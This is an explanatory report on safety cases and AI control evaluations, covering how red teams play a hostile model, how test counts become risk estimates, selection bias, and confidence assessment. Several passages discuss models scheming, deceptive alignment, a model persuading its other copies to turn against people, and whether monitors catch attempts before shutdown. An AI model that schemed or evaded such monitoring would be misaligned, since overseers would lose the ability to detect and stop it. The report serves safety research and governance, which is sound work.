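# Safety cases and AI control evaluations as both engineering and advice to decision-makers

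## Safety cases, control evaluations and the two jobs they do

Before a company releases a new AI model, its executives usually decide whether it is safe enough to use, with a board, a government and the public looking on. Few executives can inspect the model themselves, so they rely on specialists to prepare documents such as safety cases and tests such as control evaluations. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. A control evaluation shows how well a company's safeguards would hold if the AI model were trying to cause harm. Preparing either one involves both engineering, because specialists find and repair faults, and advice, because they tell others how much risk remains.

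### The parts of a safety case

The UK Ministry of Defence has required safety cases for the equipment it buys since 1996, and writers on AI usually start from its definition. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), a chapter of the ministry's online safety manual, defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe. The definition ties the case to one application and one environment, so putting the system to another use requires a new argument.

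Suppose a company wants an AI model to pay its suppliers' invoices. The claim in its safety case is that over the next year, in this accounts office, the model will not send money to a bank account that the company has not approved. The argument, which connects the evidence to the claim, is that a separate program compares every payment with a list of approved accounts and only one clerk can change the list, so money can reach an unapproved account only if the program or the clerk fails. The evidence comes from a trial in which the program stopped all 500 payments to unapproved accounts, and an audit that found no improper change to the list in two years.

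A defeater is a specific reason why a claim in a safety case might be false. For example, every payment in the trial was in pounds, but the company pays a third of its suppliers in euros, through a different bank connection. The company can repeat the trial in euros or narrow the claim to payments in pounds, but running more trials in pounds would not address the defeater.

The ministry's manual says project teams should attack a safety case in this way, trying to refute its arguments and recording any counter-evidence they find. ASEMS also ranks arguments by strength. Deductive arguments, where the evidence already contains the conclusion, come first. Inductive arguments, which go beyond the cases observed (as the payments example does), come next, and appeals to expert judgement or custom come last. The manual also treats a team's conclusion that its system is not safe enough as a valid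 result.

### From British industry to AI

Safety cases developed in British industries where one accident could kill many people. Nuclear operators came first. Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, no plant may run without a licence, and the licence requires a safety case. The offshore oil industry followed after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 men. The railways adopted safety cases in 1994, when privatisation was splitting the network among many companies, and defence procurement adopted them in 1996.

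Under the older approach, regulators wrote detailed rules. *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002), a paper by an Australian offshore safety official, gives the example of a 1965 regulation that forbade anyone to use a power press after its tools were set until an appointed person had tested every safety device on it. Under a safety case regime, the regulator sets a goal and the operator has to show that it has met that goal. The reasoning is that whoever creates a risk should control it, and that the operator knows the plant better than any inspector can.

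Safety cases are widely used, but how well they work is less certain. Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016), in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, reviewed six British industries and found no empirical evidence that regulation by safety case works better than regulation without it. Industries had adopted the method because it seemed sensible to write the reasoning down. Aircraft certification does not require safety cases, yet accident rates are extremely low. Practitioners still mostly favour safety cases, including Haddon-Cave, the judge who investigated the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod whose safety case had missed the fatal hazard. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he called them invaluable when people use them properly.

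Two papers brought the method to advanced AI in 2024. The earlier, *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), notes that researchers and legislators had been asking developers (the companies that train and deploy AI models) for proof of safety without saying what the proof should look like. It proposes that the developer describe the whole system and its setting, list the outcomes it must prevent, and justify its assumptions about the setting. The developer then divides the system into parts and argues that neither any part alone nor the parts together are likely to cause a catastrophe. The paper offers a 0.1% chance over the period of use as an illustrative threshold for "likely".

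Clymer and colleagues sorted the possible arguments into four kinds. An inability argument is that the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. A control argument is that the model might cause one if left alone, but the safeguards around it would prevent this. A trustworthiness argument is that the model would behave well even where it could do great harm. In a deference argument, AI advisers at least as credible as human experts vouch for the system. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to use the four in that order as models grew stronger, since each works for systems too capable for the one before.

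Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, paid more attention to the institutions. In their account, the developer writes the safety case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and a decision-maker such as the board or a regulator receives the result. They treat the system as unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. They also distinguished safety cases from safety frameworks, in which developers say how they plan to identify and respond to serious risks. Several developers have published these frameworks voluntarily since 2023 (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). A framework is a policy for all of a company's leading models, while a safety case concerns one system. The safety case must also defend the framework. If the policy allows release below some level of dangerous capability, the safety case must explain why that level is low enough.

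The ideas in both papers spread quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, made safety cases a research programme in the same year. Its staff judged that too many scientific questions were open for anyone to write a full safety case for models much more capable than those of the day, so they proposed starting with sketches. A safety case sketch, or template, outlines the argument a safety case would make, before all the evidence exists. AISI wanted the sketches to be detailed even where the details were guesses, reasoning that readers can find holes more easily in a detailed argument than in a general one. Government institutes, companies and nonprofits have since written several sketches.

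Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), specialists from the older industries, accept in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that work on AI safety cases has been influential, but object that researchers borrowed the name and left out much of the practice. In aerospace or nuclear power, a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of service, whereas the AI versions mostly address the decision to deploy. The three specialists point out that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout development, and that a test flight without a crash is only one part of the argument. The objection matters for the engineering job because someone who starts a safety case when the model is finished can advise on its release and ask for better safeguards, but can no longer change how the developer trained it.

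A risk report, a newer kind of document, gathers the evidence for and against serious risk at a company. Unlike a safety case, it does not have to argue that the system is safe. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sets rules for the contents, redaction and external review of these reports in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

### Standing in for a hostile model

Control measures are safeguards meant to prevent serious harm even if the AI model is trying to cause it. Developers need to know whether these measures work before a hostile model appears, so in a control evaluation a red team plays the part of one. The red team, made up of people or of AI models that people direct, tries to cause a stated harm while the control measures are running, and the testers count how often it succeeds. The test doesn't establish whether the real model is hostile. Control arguments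 rest on what Clymer and colleagues describe as a conservative assumption, that some models will pursue the best strategy for harm available to them. How much a low count shows therefore depends on the red team's effort and skill, and AISI asks for positive reasons to believe that the team was capable and had an incentive to succeed. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), Greenblatt, Shlegeris, Sachan and Roger introduced the approach in *AI control* (2023).

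### Building and advising

Some safety research changes the AI system. A training method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is useful even if nobody outside the engineering team hears of it. Other research informs decisions about AI. Measuring how much a model could help a novice make a weapon doesn't change the model, so the measurement matters only if someone acts on it, for example if an executive holds back a release or a government writes a rule. This report calls these two kinds of work "building" and "advising". We can tell which job a piece of research does by considering what would be lost if no decision-maker read it and what would be lost if no engineer acted on it.

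A control evaluation would lose something either way. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a red team makes 400 attempts and causes the harm in 12. The engineers study the 12 and find that nine got past the same control measure, which they replace. The red team then makes 400 fresh attempts against the repaired system and succeeds in two. The engineers now have a better system, and the executive can weigh the risk of the release against its value, knowing that an attacker about as good as this red team succeeded in two of 400 attempts.

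The builder and the adviser need slightly different things from the test. Engineers want as many and as varied failures as the red team can produce, and the 12 were useful to them because they pointed to a fault. For the executive, the 12 are out of date once that fault is repaired. The second count is also of little use as advice if the red team only repeated its old attempts, because it would then show only that the engineers had fixed the faults they knew about. A test can serve both readers only if someone plans it for both.

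Writing a safety case has a similar double effect, as examples from older industries show. Wilkinson describes an operator that had added a pipeline to a 1970s offshore platform. While preparing the safety case, its staff realised that long stretches of pressure relief pipe had no emergency shutdown valves, and the company spent about £6 million fixing this. Another operator, anticipating safety case regulations, moved its workers' living quarters to a separate structure at the end of a 70-metre bridge. Wilkinson concluded that the main benefit comes from preparing the safety case, more than from the finished document.

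Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry into Piper Alpha, took much the same view. According to Sujan and colleagues, he held that a safety case should primarily assure the operator that its own approach to safety is sound, and secondarily satisfy the regulator. The defence manual gives a safety case's summary report two advisory functions. The report assures the person responsible for safety that the project is managing the risks, and it shows the system's users where the main risks lie so that they can decide, for example, whether to operate outside the design limits. Feakins and colleagues find a "dual function" in the record of risk reduction that supports a safety case for AI. It gives developers evidence that they have considered the risks systematically, and it lets outsiders see that the developers took the right steps at the right stage.

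### Rigour and persuasiveness

The quality of a safety case does not always match the safety of the installation. Wilkinson reports that British inspectors found well-run installations with poor safety cases, and poor installations whose safety cases made conditions look better than they were. Operators of the second kind have built badly but have still produced a document that readers might believe.

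Rigour here means how closely the strength of a document's claims matches the evidence. Persuasiveness means how effectively the document gets readers to accept its conclusion, whether or not the evidence supports it. The ministry's definition requires something close to both, since a safety case must be "valid" and "compelling". Sujan and colleagues found that many industries had never settled how a reviewer should judge whether a safety case is compelling. A company lacks rigour if it calls a risk "very low" on weak evidence, or if it says it cannot rule out a danger that its own tests have almost ruled out.

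Matching a claim to its evidence often doesn't conflict with making the document easier to believe. If the company in the payments example repeats its trial in euros and the program again stops every bad payment, the claim has better support and readers have better reason to accept it. Redrawing a muddled diagram makes the document easier to believe without changing how well the claim matches the evidence. The two aims conflict when a change would help one and harm the other, as deleting the sentence about euros would. A busy finance director would find the document easier to approve, but its claim would cover all payments while its evidence covered only some. Restoring the sentence would improve the match, but the director might then refuse approval.

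Under this test, a critic who alleges a conflict should be able to point to the sentence, number or omission that shows it. Suspicion of a company that assesses its own product is not enough, because an author with a bad motive may still write an accurate document. The test also needs a named reader. An outside reviewer (a body separate from the developer that checks its safety case or risk report) who discovers the missing euros will trust the rest of the document less. For that reader, the deletion has made the document both less rigorous and less persuasive, so the two aims do not conflict.

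### What each party wants from the document

Buhl and colleagues list three uses a developer has for a safety case: senior managers can use it to decide on a training run or a release, engineers can use it throughout a system's life to see which safeguards are missing, and the company can use it to build trust with customers and governments. The first two uses require rigour, but the third requires convincing the reader, and the developer also hopes to sell the product. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), an outside assessment of a safety case written by Google's AI laboratory, warns that when developers write their own safety cases, confirmation bias and conflicting incentives can weaken the argument.

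A government institute such as AISI wants to learn what evidence would be enough to show that a model is safe, ideally before that model exists. Gaps in an unfinished argument show it where research is needed, and publishing an argument lets academics and rival companies challenge it. AISI staff said they expected the 2024 safety case sketches to fall well short of providing high confidence.

Nonprofit evaluators such as METR, which has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, want claims precise enough to check and enough access to check them. A summary that satisfies a board may be useless to them. The defence manual similarly distinguishes between the person who approves a system, who needs a concise account of how strong and complete the arguments are, and a regulator, who needs far more technical detail. Outsiders without legal powers can check only what the developer chooses to disclose.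 The reviewers of the DeepMind safety case could assess it because the company had published it.

A regulator wants to know whether the developer has met its obligations, and where to send its inspectors. Buhl and colleagues describe two ways regulators could use safety cases: a mild version, in which developers submit them so that officials can learn from them, and a strong one, in which officials use them to judge whether a company has obeyed the law. The strong version demands more of the regulator's staff, who must judge each argument on its merits instead of checking it against a list of rules. In Britain's offshore industry, once the regulator had accepted a safety case, the operator committed an offence by running the platform in a way that departed from it. AI developers have so far written most of their safety cases under their own policies. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the Centre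 for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, welcomed the openness of the new risk reports but added that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

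## How test results become a risk estimate

An executive deciding on a release needs to know how likely the deployed model is to cause harm. Estimating this from the red team's count of successes requires a little arithmetic and several assumptions that the test cannot check. The worked examples below use invented numbers.

### From a count to an upper bound

A red team makes 300 attempts to cause a harm, and all of them fail. The true success rate may still be above zero, because a red team that succeeds once in 500 attempts on average would fail 300 times in a row more than half the time. Statisticians therefore calculate how high the true rate could be before 300 straight failures became surprising. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, the chance of 300 straight failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and it would be smaller at higher success rates. The testers can call 1% a 95%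 upper bound, meaning that their method produces a bound below the true rate at most 5% of the time.

The bound is roughly three divided by the number of attempts. Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it for side effects that no patient in a trial suffered. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who pool trial results, warns that a drug may cause an effect nobody detected, so readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule can make a side effect look more common than it is. Likewise, the 1% bound is the highest success rate that fits the red team's record reasonably well, and the true rate may be far lower.

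The method also works when some attempts succeed. In the earlier example, the red team succeeded in two of 400 attempts against the repaired system. The observed success rate is 0.5%, but the 95% upper bound is about 1.6%.

Ruling out rarer harms takes far more testing. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that testers need 299 clean trials to rule out a rate of 1% in this way, about 3,000 to rule out one in 1,000, and about 30,000 to rule out one in 10,000. Kaur argues that a few hundred clean trials are strong evidence of safety if an unsafe system would cause the harm often, but almost no evidence if even an unsafe system would cause it only once in 100,000 trials.

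All these figures assume the attempts are independent. If the 300 attempts are 30 ideas with ten variations each, attempts based on the same idea tend to fail together. With a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, a standard correction that Kaur describes divides the count by 1.9. That leaves the equivalent of about 158 independent attempts and a bound of about 1.9%.

The count shrinks much further if the attackers learn as they go. Kaur counts 100 attempts by one expert as a single trial if each attempt is shaped by the one before. By that rule, 300 attempts by six adaptive experts would count as six trials. Even if none of them succeeded, six trials cannot rule out a 39% chance that the next expert would get through. This is a problem for control evaluations because a red team needs to adapt to represent a hostile model well.

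### From one attempt to a whole deployment

A deployed model may have many chances to cause harm. If it makes 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses a simpler measure, the failure rate multiplied by the number of uses, which here gives one expected successful attempt. That measure suits frequent, minor failures, but the probability of at least one success matters more when a single success would be catastrophic.

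The model will make these attempts only if it is hostile. Suppose the company's specialists put the chance of that at 5%. The risk estimate is then 5% of 63%, or about 3%. Although this calculation uses a 95% upper bound, its result is not one, because the specialists' 5% is a judgement with no known error rate.

The table shows what happens when one input changes and the others stay as they were.

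| What changes | Success rate per attempt | Chance that a hostile model succeeds at least once | Risk estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | 63% | 3.2% |
| The red team makes 3,000 clean attempts instead of 300 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| The real model succeeds more often than the bound allows | 3% | 95% | 4.8% |
| The company catches one failed attempt in ten, then ends the deployment | 1% | 9% | 0.5% |
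| The company always catches the first failed attempt, then ends the deployment | 1% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Specialists put the chance of hostility at 1% | 1% | 63% | 0.6% |
| Specialists put the chance of hostility at 50% | 1% | 63% | 32% |

Ten times as much testing cuts the risk estimate to about a seventh. Catching one failed attempt in ten has about the same effect, and always catching the first failed attempt cuts the estimate to about a sixtieth, because the model then gets only one try. Detection that stops further attempts is hard to test, though. A control evaluation can measure how often a monitor raises the alarm, but someone must then believe the alarm and switch off a system that may be earning money.

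The risk estimate is proportional to the probability that the model is hostile, which the evaluation does not measure. If one specialist puts that probability at 1% and another at 50%, their risk estimates will differ by a factor of 50, however many attempts the red team makes. A developer can avoid this disagreement by assuming that the model is hostile, as is common in control arguments, but the estimate in this example would then be 63%.

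A poor match between test and deployment matters far more when detection keeps the estimate low than when the estimate is already close to its ceiling. If the company always catches the first failed attempt, and the real model succeeds half the time instead of 1% of the time, the estimate rises from 0.05% to 2.5%. When the estimate is already 3.2%, tripling the success rate only raises it to 4.8%, because it cannot exceed the 5% chance that the model is hostile.

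The real model might succeed more often than the red team because it is more capable, or because it meets opportunities that the testers did not reproduce. Kaur shows that a test that finds no failures does not by itself limit the harm possible in deployment. The harm might arise only in situations that are very rare in the test but very common in deployment, so a risk estimate also requires assuming, or showing separately, that the test resembles deployment.

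The estimate also depends on an assumption about whether a model keeps its progress after a failure. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, reanalysed a published test of a four-stage task, in which two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models had each failed all ten runs at every stage. They calculated how many attempts a deployed model could make before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%. From the same test record, the answer is at least 169 if every failure sends the model back to the start, and ten if the model keeps its progress.

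Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also assume that no hidden cause links the attempts. Suppose a harm has two stages and the model passes each 1% of the time. It passes both on the first try once in 10,000 times if the stages are independent, but once in 100 times if a single weakness opens both. Joshua Clymer, who co-wrote a sketch of a control safety case, concluded in Redwood Research's *Takeaways from sketching a control safety case* that control evaluations rest on many judgement calls.

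### Why using a test twice biases the estimate

The count from a test stops being a fair basis for the risk estimate once engineers have used that same test to improve the system.

Suppose engineers build 20 designs for their control measures. Each fails 5% of the time, but the engineers don't know this, so they run 100 trials on each and keep the one with the fewest failures. By luck, some designs will show seven or eight failures and others two or three. The best of the 20 will show about 1.4 failures on average. Choosing that design is reasonable engineering, but an executive who hears that it failed about 1% of the time will think it several times safer than it is.

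An upper bound does not correct for choosing the design with the best test result. One failure in 100 trials gives a 95% upper bound of about 4.7%, which is below the true rate of 5%. A bound below the true rate would occur about 4% of the time for a single design picked in advance, but about 53% of the time for the best of 20 designs. The 95% confidence level applies to a test run once, and the engineers ran it 20 times and reported only the best result.

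Developers have selected results in this way with ordinary performance scores. Chatbot Arena is a public website where people compare answers from anonymous AI models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private versions there before releasing Llama 4, and that some developers could choose which scores to publish. (Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a competing developer.) The paper also showed by experiment and simulation that picking the best score raises the published figure. This bias can arise without cheating, and *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) explains that it remains even when testers use fresh tasks only once, because sorting by score selects for luck as well as ability.

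Reporting only the best of several versions matters more for some claims than for others. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) examined 394 gaps between neighbouring models on a leaderboard and found only three large enough to distinguish from chance, so hidden selection could overturn few real findings. That is less reassuring for a safety case, which depends on the failure rate itself and not on which system ranks higher. The same paper notes that outsiders cannot apply a fixed correction when they don't know how many versions a developer tried. A safety case reviewer who sees only the winning design's result has the same difficulty.

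Repairs bias the estimate in a similar way. Suppose a system fails 5% of the time, with three percentage points coming from weaknesses that the red team found and two from weaknesses that it missed. The engineers then repair everything the red team found. If the red team repeats its old attacks 300 times, it will never succeed, and the rule of three will give an upper bound of 1%, even though the true failure rate is 2%.

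Statisticians have studied this problem as adaptive data analysis. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated it with random data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They gave each of 20,000 imaginary cases 10,000 random measurements and a random label, so the measurements could not help predict the label. They set half the cases aside as test data. Then they used the test data both to check which measurements seemed to go with the label and to score a prediction rule built from the best 500. The rule appeared to be right more than 63% of the time, although its true accuracy was 50%.

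### Fresh attackers and their cost

Engineers can avoid the bias by choosing a design with one set of tests and estimating its failure rate with another. In the example with 20 designs, they could use the 2,000 trials to pick the winner, then have a red team that wasn't involved in the choice make 300 new attempts, which adds only 15% to the number of trials. Kaur recommends that independent bodies withhold some tests from developers, and that developers commit to their decision criteria before they see the results.

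The engineers should repair any fault the new red team finds, but the new attacks then become known attacks, so the next estimate needs another set. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives a formula for the number of test cases required. To be 95% confident that the failure rates from 20 rounds of repair are all accurate to within two percentage points, the engineers would need about 8,400 new cases in each round, or nearly 170,000 in total. If they chose all 20 versions in advance, instead of basing each on the last result, one set of 8,400 would be enough. The formula is conservative, and a company that needs an estimate only for the final version can manage with far fewer cases. However, it is harder to find new skilled people who have never seen the defences than to find new test data.

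Dwork and colleagues devised a way for analysts to reuse test data, which they can access only through a program. If an analyst's result holds up on the test data, the program confirms this and reveals nothing more. If it does not, the program returns a figure with random noise added, and after a set number of these noisy answers it stops responding. In the experiment with random data, this method prevented the false 63% accuracy result.

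An outside team could run a control evaluation on the same principle, keeping its attacks secret and reporting only whether the system passed. The estimate would stay sound for longer, but the engineers would not learn which attack worked and why, which is what they most need to know. The mathematical guarantee also assumes that the test cases are independent random samples, and attacks are not independent random samples when the team adapts them to the defences.

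Results are also biased when a team checks them every day and stops testing once they look good, because it will tend to stop on a lucky day. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a stopping rule that accounts for this repeated checking. After each trial, the testers calculate an upper bound on the chance that the next trial will produce a failure they have not seen before, and they stop when the bound falls below a level they chose in advance. This rule too assumes random samples, so it suits tests of everyday use better than tests against a determined attacker.

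### Stating confidence in a safety claim

Even with fresh attackers, an executive who reads "3%" does not know how far to trust the reasoning behind it. Many safety cases give no number, only a claim for the reader to accept or reject. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) took one such claim, that deploying an AI system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk", and tried to work out how confident a reader should be that the argument for it holds.

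This confidence is separate from any probability inside the claim. Barrett and colleagues compare it with the reliability of a weather forecast, which is 95% if past predictions of a sunny day were right 19 times in 20. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby, engineers who specialise in safety-critical software, argue that every safety case should state both how safe the system is and how confident its assessors are. For a critical aircraft system, these might be less than one failure in a billion hours, with 95% confidence. They think red-teaming and random testing of AI models provide very low confidence, because nobody understands in detail how the models work.

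Barrett and colleagues used Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0. Assessors first check that the argument is logically sound. They then search for defeaters and either answer them or record them as remaining doubts. They give each basic claim a probability and combine the results only after completing these steps.

Barrett and colleagues tried this on a small part of a safety case, the claim that a company would detect a new kind of AI-assisted cyberattack and take its system offline within seven days. The argument had seven parts. Three were claims that the company would detect the attack in one day, revise its safety case in five, and shut the system down in one more. Three were assumptions about the evidence for those claims, and the seventh was that no time would pass between the steps.

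One way to combine the seven probabilities is to multiply them, which assumes they are independent. With illustrative values between 60% and 90%, this gave an overall confidence of about 17%. A more cautious way is to add up the doubts and subtract the total from 100%. The doubts came to 150%, so confidence fell to zero. To reach 95% overall by either method, the assessors would need about 99.3% confidence in each part. A complete safety case has many more than seven parts, so each would need an even higher figure. Both methods also penalise thoroughness, because every uncertain claim an author adds lowers the overall confidence.

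Someone has to estimate the probabilities, and many concern future events, such as whether managers would shut down a profitable system. In place of a panel of experts, Barrett and colleagues used 50 copies of a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, each playing a role such as economist or policy analyst. The copies gave their estimates, received a summary of one another's answers, and revised their estimates over up to five rounds. On 100 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus whose answers were already known, the panel's probabilities matched what happened better than those of the site's users. The panel then assessed eight defeaters to the full safety case. It gave seven of them a 62% to 73% chance of being true, including the objection that developers have reasons not to shut their systems down.

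Barrett and colleagues got similar answers when they repeated the exercise, and they count this consistency as an advantage over human experts, whose judgements vary. Consistent answers can still be wrong, and 50 copies of one model are likely to share its mistakes. The Metaculus result is better evidence, but it comes from one set of general questions, and Barrett and colleagues say the approach needs more work before anyone relies on it for cyber risk.

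They also left open whether any practical method would reach the confidence that a catastrophic risk demands, what level would be enough, and how to assess the risk from attacks that nobody has yet imagined. Monitoring may miss such attacks because nobody has imagined them. In 19 interviews that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 practitioners took a negative view of putting numbers on confidence and only one took a positive view.

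Bloomfield and Rushby advise against taking the overall figure at face value and recommend using it for comparisons, and Barrett and colleagues came to agree. Comparisons mostly help builders. In the seven-day example, the team could ask which of two defeaters to investigate first: evidence that some attacks go unnoticed for weeks, or evidence that managers ignore shutdown procedures under pressure. Answering the first would raise overall confidence from 17% to 25%, and answering the second only to 20%. The first also looked more likely to be true and easier to investigate, so the team would start there. An executive who has to approve or refuse a release gets less help, because that decision depends on the absolute level of confidence.

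Barrett and colleagues suggest giving the executive a diagram that shows the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument and how far reviewers agree, alongside the risk estimate. They also suggest that future safety cases put the probability inside the claim, for example that the chance of harm above a stated sum is no more than a stated percentage. A company that used the control evaluation above to claim a risk of no more than 3% would have to defend its 5% chance of hostility and its limit of 100 attempts, and a reviewer could challenge each separately.

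## The view that one document can do both jobs

Supporters of safety cases think it is worth defending a claim such as "the risk is no more than 3%" even when the figure is rough. Having to defend the claim leads engineers to look for faults they might otherwise miss, and executives who read the defence can see what the figure depends on. On this view, engineering and advice seldom conflict, because executives usually need to hear about the same weaknesses that engineers need to repair.

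### Benefits of writing the argument down

Buhl and colleagues point out that developers already make safety arguments but leave parts of them unstated. A company that releases a model because it scored below some limit on a test of dangerous skills assumes that the test covers the right skills, that a model below the limit cannot do serious harm, and that nobody will make the model much more capable after release. Writing the argument out lets colleagues question each assumption.

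They illustrate this with a sketch for an imaginary model that anyone with a free account can use. The safety requirement is that the model has less than a one in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The argument is that the model lacks the skills to cause one. The evidence includes expert advice on which skills would be dangerous, tests of whether the model has them, a report from outside red-teamers, and a forecast of how much the model might improve after release. The sketch allows for a year of improvements in prompting and in the software around the model. If the improvements exceed that allowance, the developer has to write a new safety case.

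No single piece of this evidence would support the claim alone. Expert advice about dangerous skills is of little use without a test for them, and today's test result may not hold next year. Because the argument connects the evidence, engineers can work out which claims fail if the forecast proves too low. Two managers who disagree about the release can also find out whether the dispute is about the experts, the tests or the forecast.

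The third benefit Buhl and colleagues describe is that the developer carries the burden of proof. Officials know less about the models than the companies do, and if they wrote detailed rules, they might lock in poor practices and give companies no reason to improve on them. Buhl and colleagues accept that outsiders can check compliance with rules more easily and that regulators can enforce them more consistently. Reviewing a safety case takes judgement, so an inadequate one may pass, and a regulator too close to the industry has more room to do it favours.

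Joshua Clymer expects most of the value of safety cases to come from clearer thinking by the researchers who write them. Clymer gives the example of a fault too rare to appear in tests but common enough to appear in use. A model might very occasionally turn against people, and then give all its other copies the argument that convinced it. Thinking about how to rule this out led Clymer to conclude that developers will probably need a varied group of models unlikely to share the same faults. A safety case can have this benefit even if nobody outside the research team reads it.

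AISI values sketches because their gaps show where research is needed. To write one for a model that does not exist yet, researchers have to assume the results of experiments not yet run or the success of unperfected methods. For example, several proposals for supervising very capable models use other AI models to help people check the work, and researchers disagree about whether this will still succeed when the models far exceed human ability. A sketch that relies on such a method shows how much of the safety argument depends on that method succeeding. AISI sees the wide disagreement among researchers as a reason to start early, before anyone has to decide whether to release a dangerous model.

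### Boundary objects and trading zones

In *Toward Safety Case Inspired Basic Research*, Teixeira and colleagues (2024) suggest how one document could serve such different people. They call a safety case a "boundary object", something that several groups can work on together while each uses it for its own purposes. The groups meet in a "trading zone", the historian of physics Peter Galison's term for a setting where different scientific cultures exchange knowledge without merging.

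Their main example, also from Galison, is the development of radio transmitters during the Second World War. Theoretical physicists saw the transmitter as an application of electrodynamics, radio engineers saw it as a design problem in which a given input had to produce a given output, and the Allied governments saw it as equipment they needed to win the war. The physicists and engineers helped each other without having to adopt each other's aims. The physicists' theory helped the engineers design microwave circuits, and the physicists picked up the engineers' habit of thinking in inputs and outputs, which later influenced their work on quantum electrodynamics.

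Engineers who test AI models could treat a safety case as something to build, and basic scientists could treat it as a source of research questions. Policymakers could write its standards into law, and regulators would need to understand its argument well enough to check compliance. Teixeira and colleagues hope for a cycle in which scientific findings strengthen safety cases and the remaining gaps show scientists what to study next.

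However, they stress that nobody can yet make a strong safety case for very advanced AI, because the basic science does not exist. They compare the situation with nuclear power, where American regulators require designers to show that a new reactor's core would suffer damage less than once in 10,000 years of operation. A detailed guide sets out which methods and assumptions designers may use in the calculation, which rests on established physics. They write that estimating the risk from an advanced AI model today is like estimating the risk from a reactor without understanding nuclear physics.

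The radio example also differs from AI safety in how quickly people learn whether they have succeeded, which weakens the analogy. A transmitter either sent a usable signal or did not, so all three groups soon knew whether their exchange had worked. A safety case about a rare catastrophe gives no such feedback, and a flawed one may look successful for years. Teixeira and colleagues acknowledge that their use of the trading zone is unorthodox, since they use it to plan future collaboration and scholars normally use it to analyse past collaborations.

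### The safety engineers' version

Feakins and colleagues, who specialise in safety-critical systems at the University of York, defend a stricter version of the view. For them, a compelling safety case is a defensible one, which engineers maintain throughout the system's life. Such a case persuades by standing up to challenge, so persuasion is compatible with rigour. This holds when the reader is able to challenge the case, but the busy finance director who never learns that the trial left out euros may still find a weak case compelling.

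Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, write that the greatest strength of safety cases is the way of thinking behind them, more than the document. One of their examples is an AI model that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. One hazard the engineers had identified was a sudden change in the dose of a drug that raises blood pressure. The model recommended a large change in 35% of cases, while doctors treating the same patients had made one in 3%. After the engineers changed the training to penalise these jumps, the model's rate fell to 8%.

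This analysis did both jobs. The engineers used it to find a fault they could repair, and a hospital could learn from it that the repaired model still made large changes more than twice as often as doctors did. But the engineers measured the improvement on the same patient cases that had exposed the fault, so a hospital would need fresh cases to estimate the rate for new patients.

Feakins and colleagues think most AI safety cases fall short of this standard, and not only because developers start them late. One template supports its claim that a model poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack with evidence, but without an argument for why that evidence is enough. Another proposal would give early training a separate safety case, although decisions at that stage affect the risks at every later one. It also implies that a company's safety culture matters as an argument only for less capable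 models. Feakins and colleagues suggest the reverse, because a powerful system that nobody fully understands depends more on the organisation running it.

Feakins and colleagues also question how AI researchers choose which harms to consider. Clymer and colleagues limited their method to catastrophes, meaning billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model with a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when it could cause harm on that scale, and who decides this. Engineers in older industries identify the hazards first, then assess how likely and severe each would be.

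Their worked example uses Goal Structuring Notation, a way of drawing a safety case as a tree of linked claims and evidence. The top claim is that an advanced AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The tree then covers two hazardous events. The first is a model having capabilities that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second is "deceptive alignment", in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing different ones. For each event, the argument covers controls during development, at deployment and after deployment, with evidence attached to each claim.

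Their most detailed example is the weapons risk. The risk begins with the training data, which contain relevant science and are too vast for developers to remove all of it. The developer therefore trains the model on human feedback to refuse dangerous requests. That training is imperfect, so the developer also teaches the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. A named person then decides whether to accept the remaining risk, including side effects that training on human feedback can cause, such as a greater tendency to flatter users.

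For deceptive alignment, the hazard is harder to define. Feakins and colleagues cite tests by OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, in which the same reasoning method cut scheming, or covert misbehaviour, from over 10% to under 1%. They suggest the developer could accept the rest as residual risk. Whoever accepts that risk would need to know how many opportunities to scheme the model will have.

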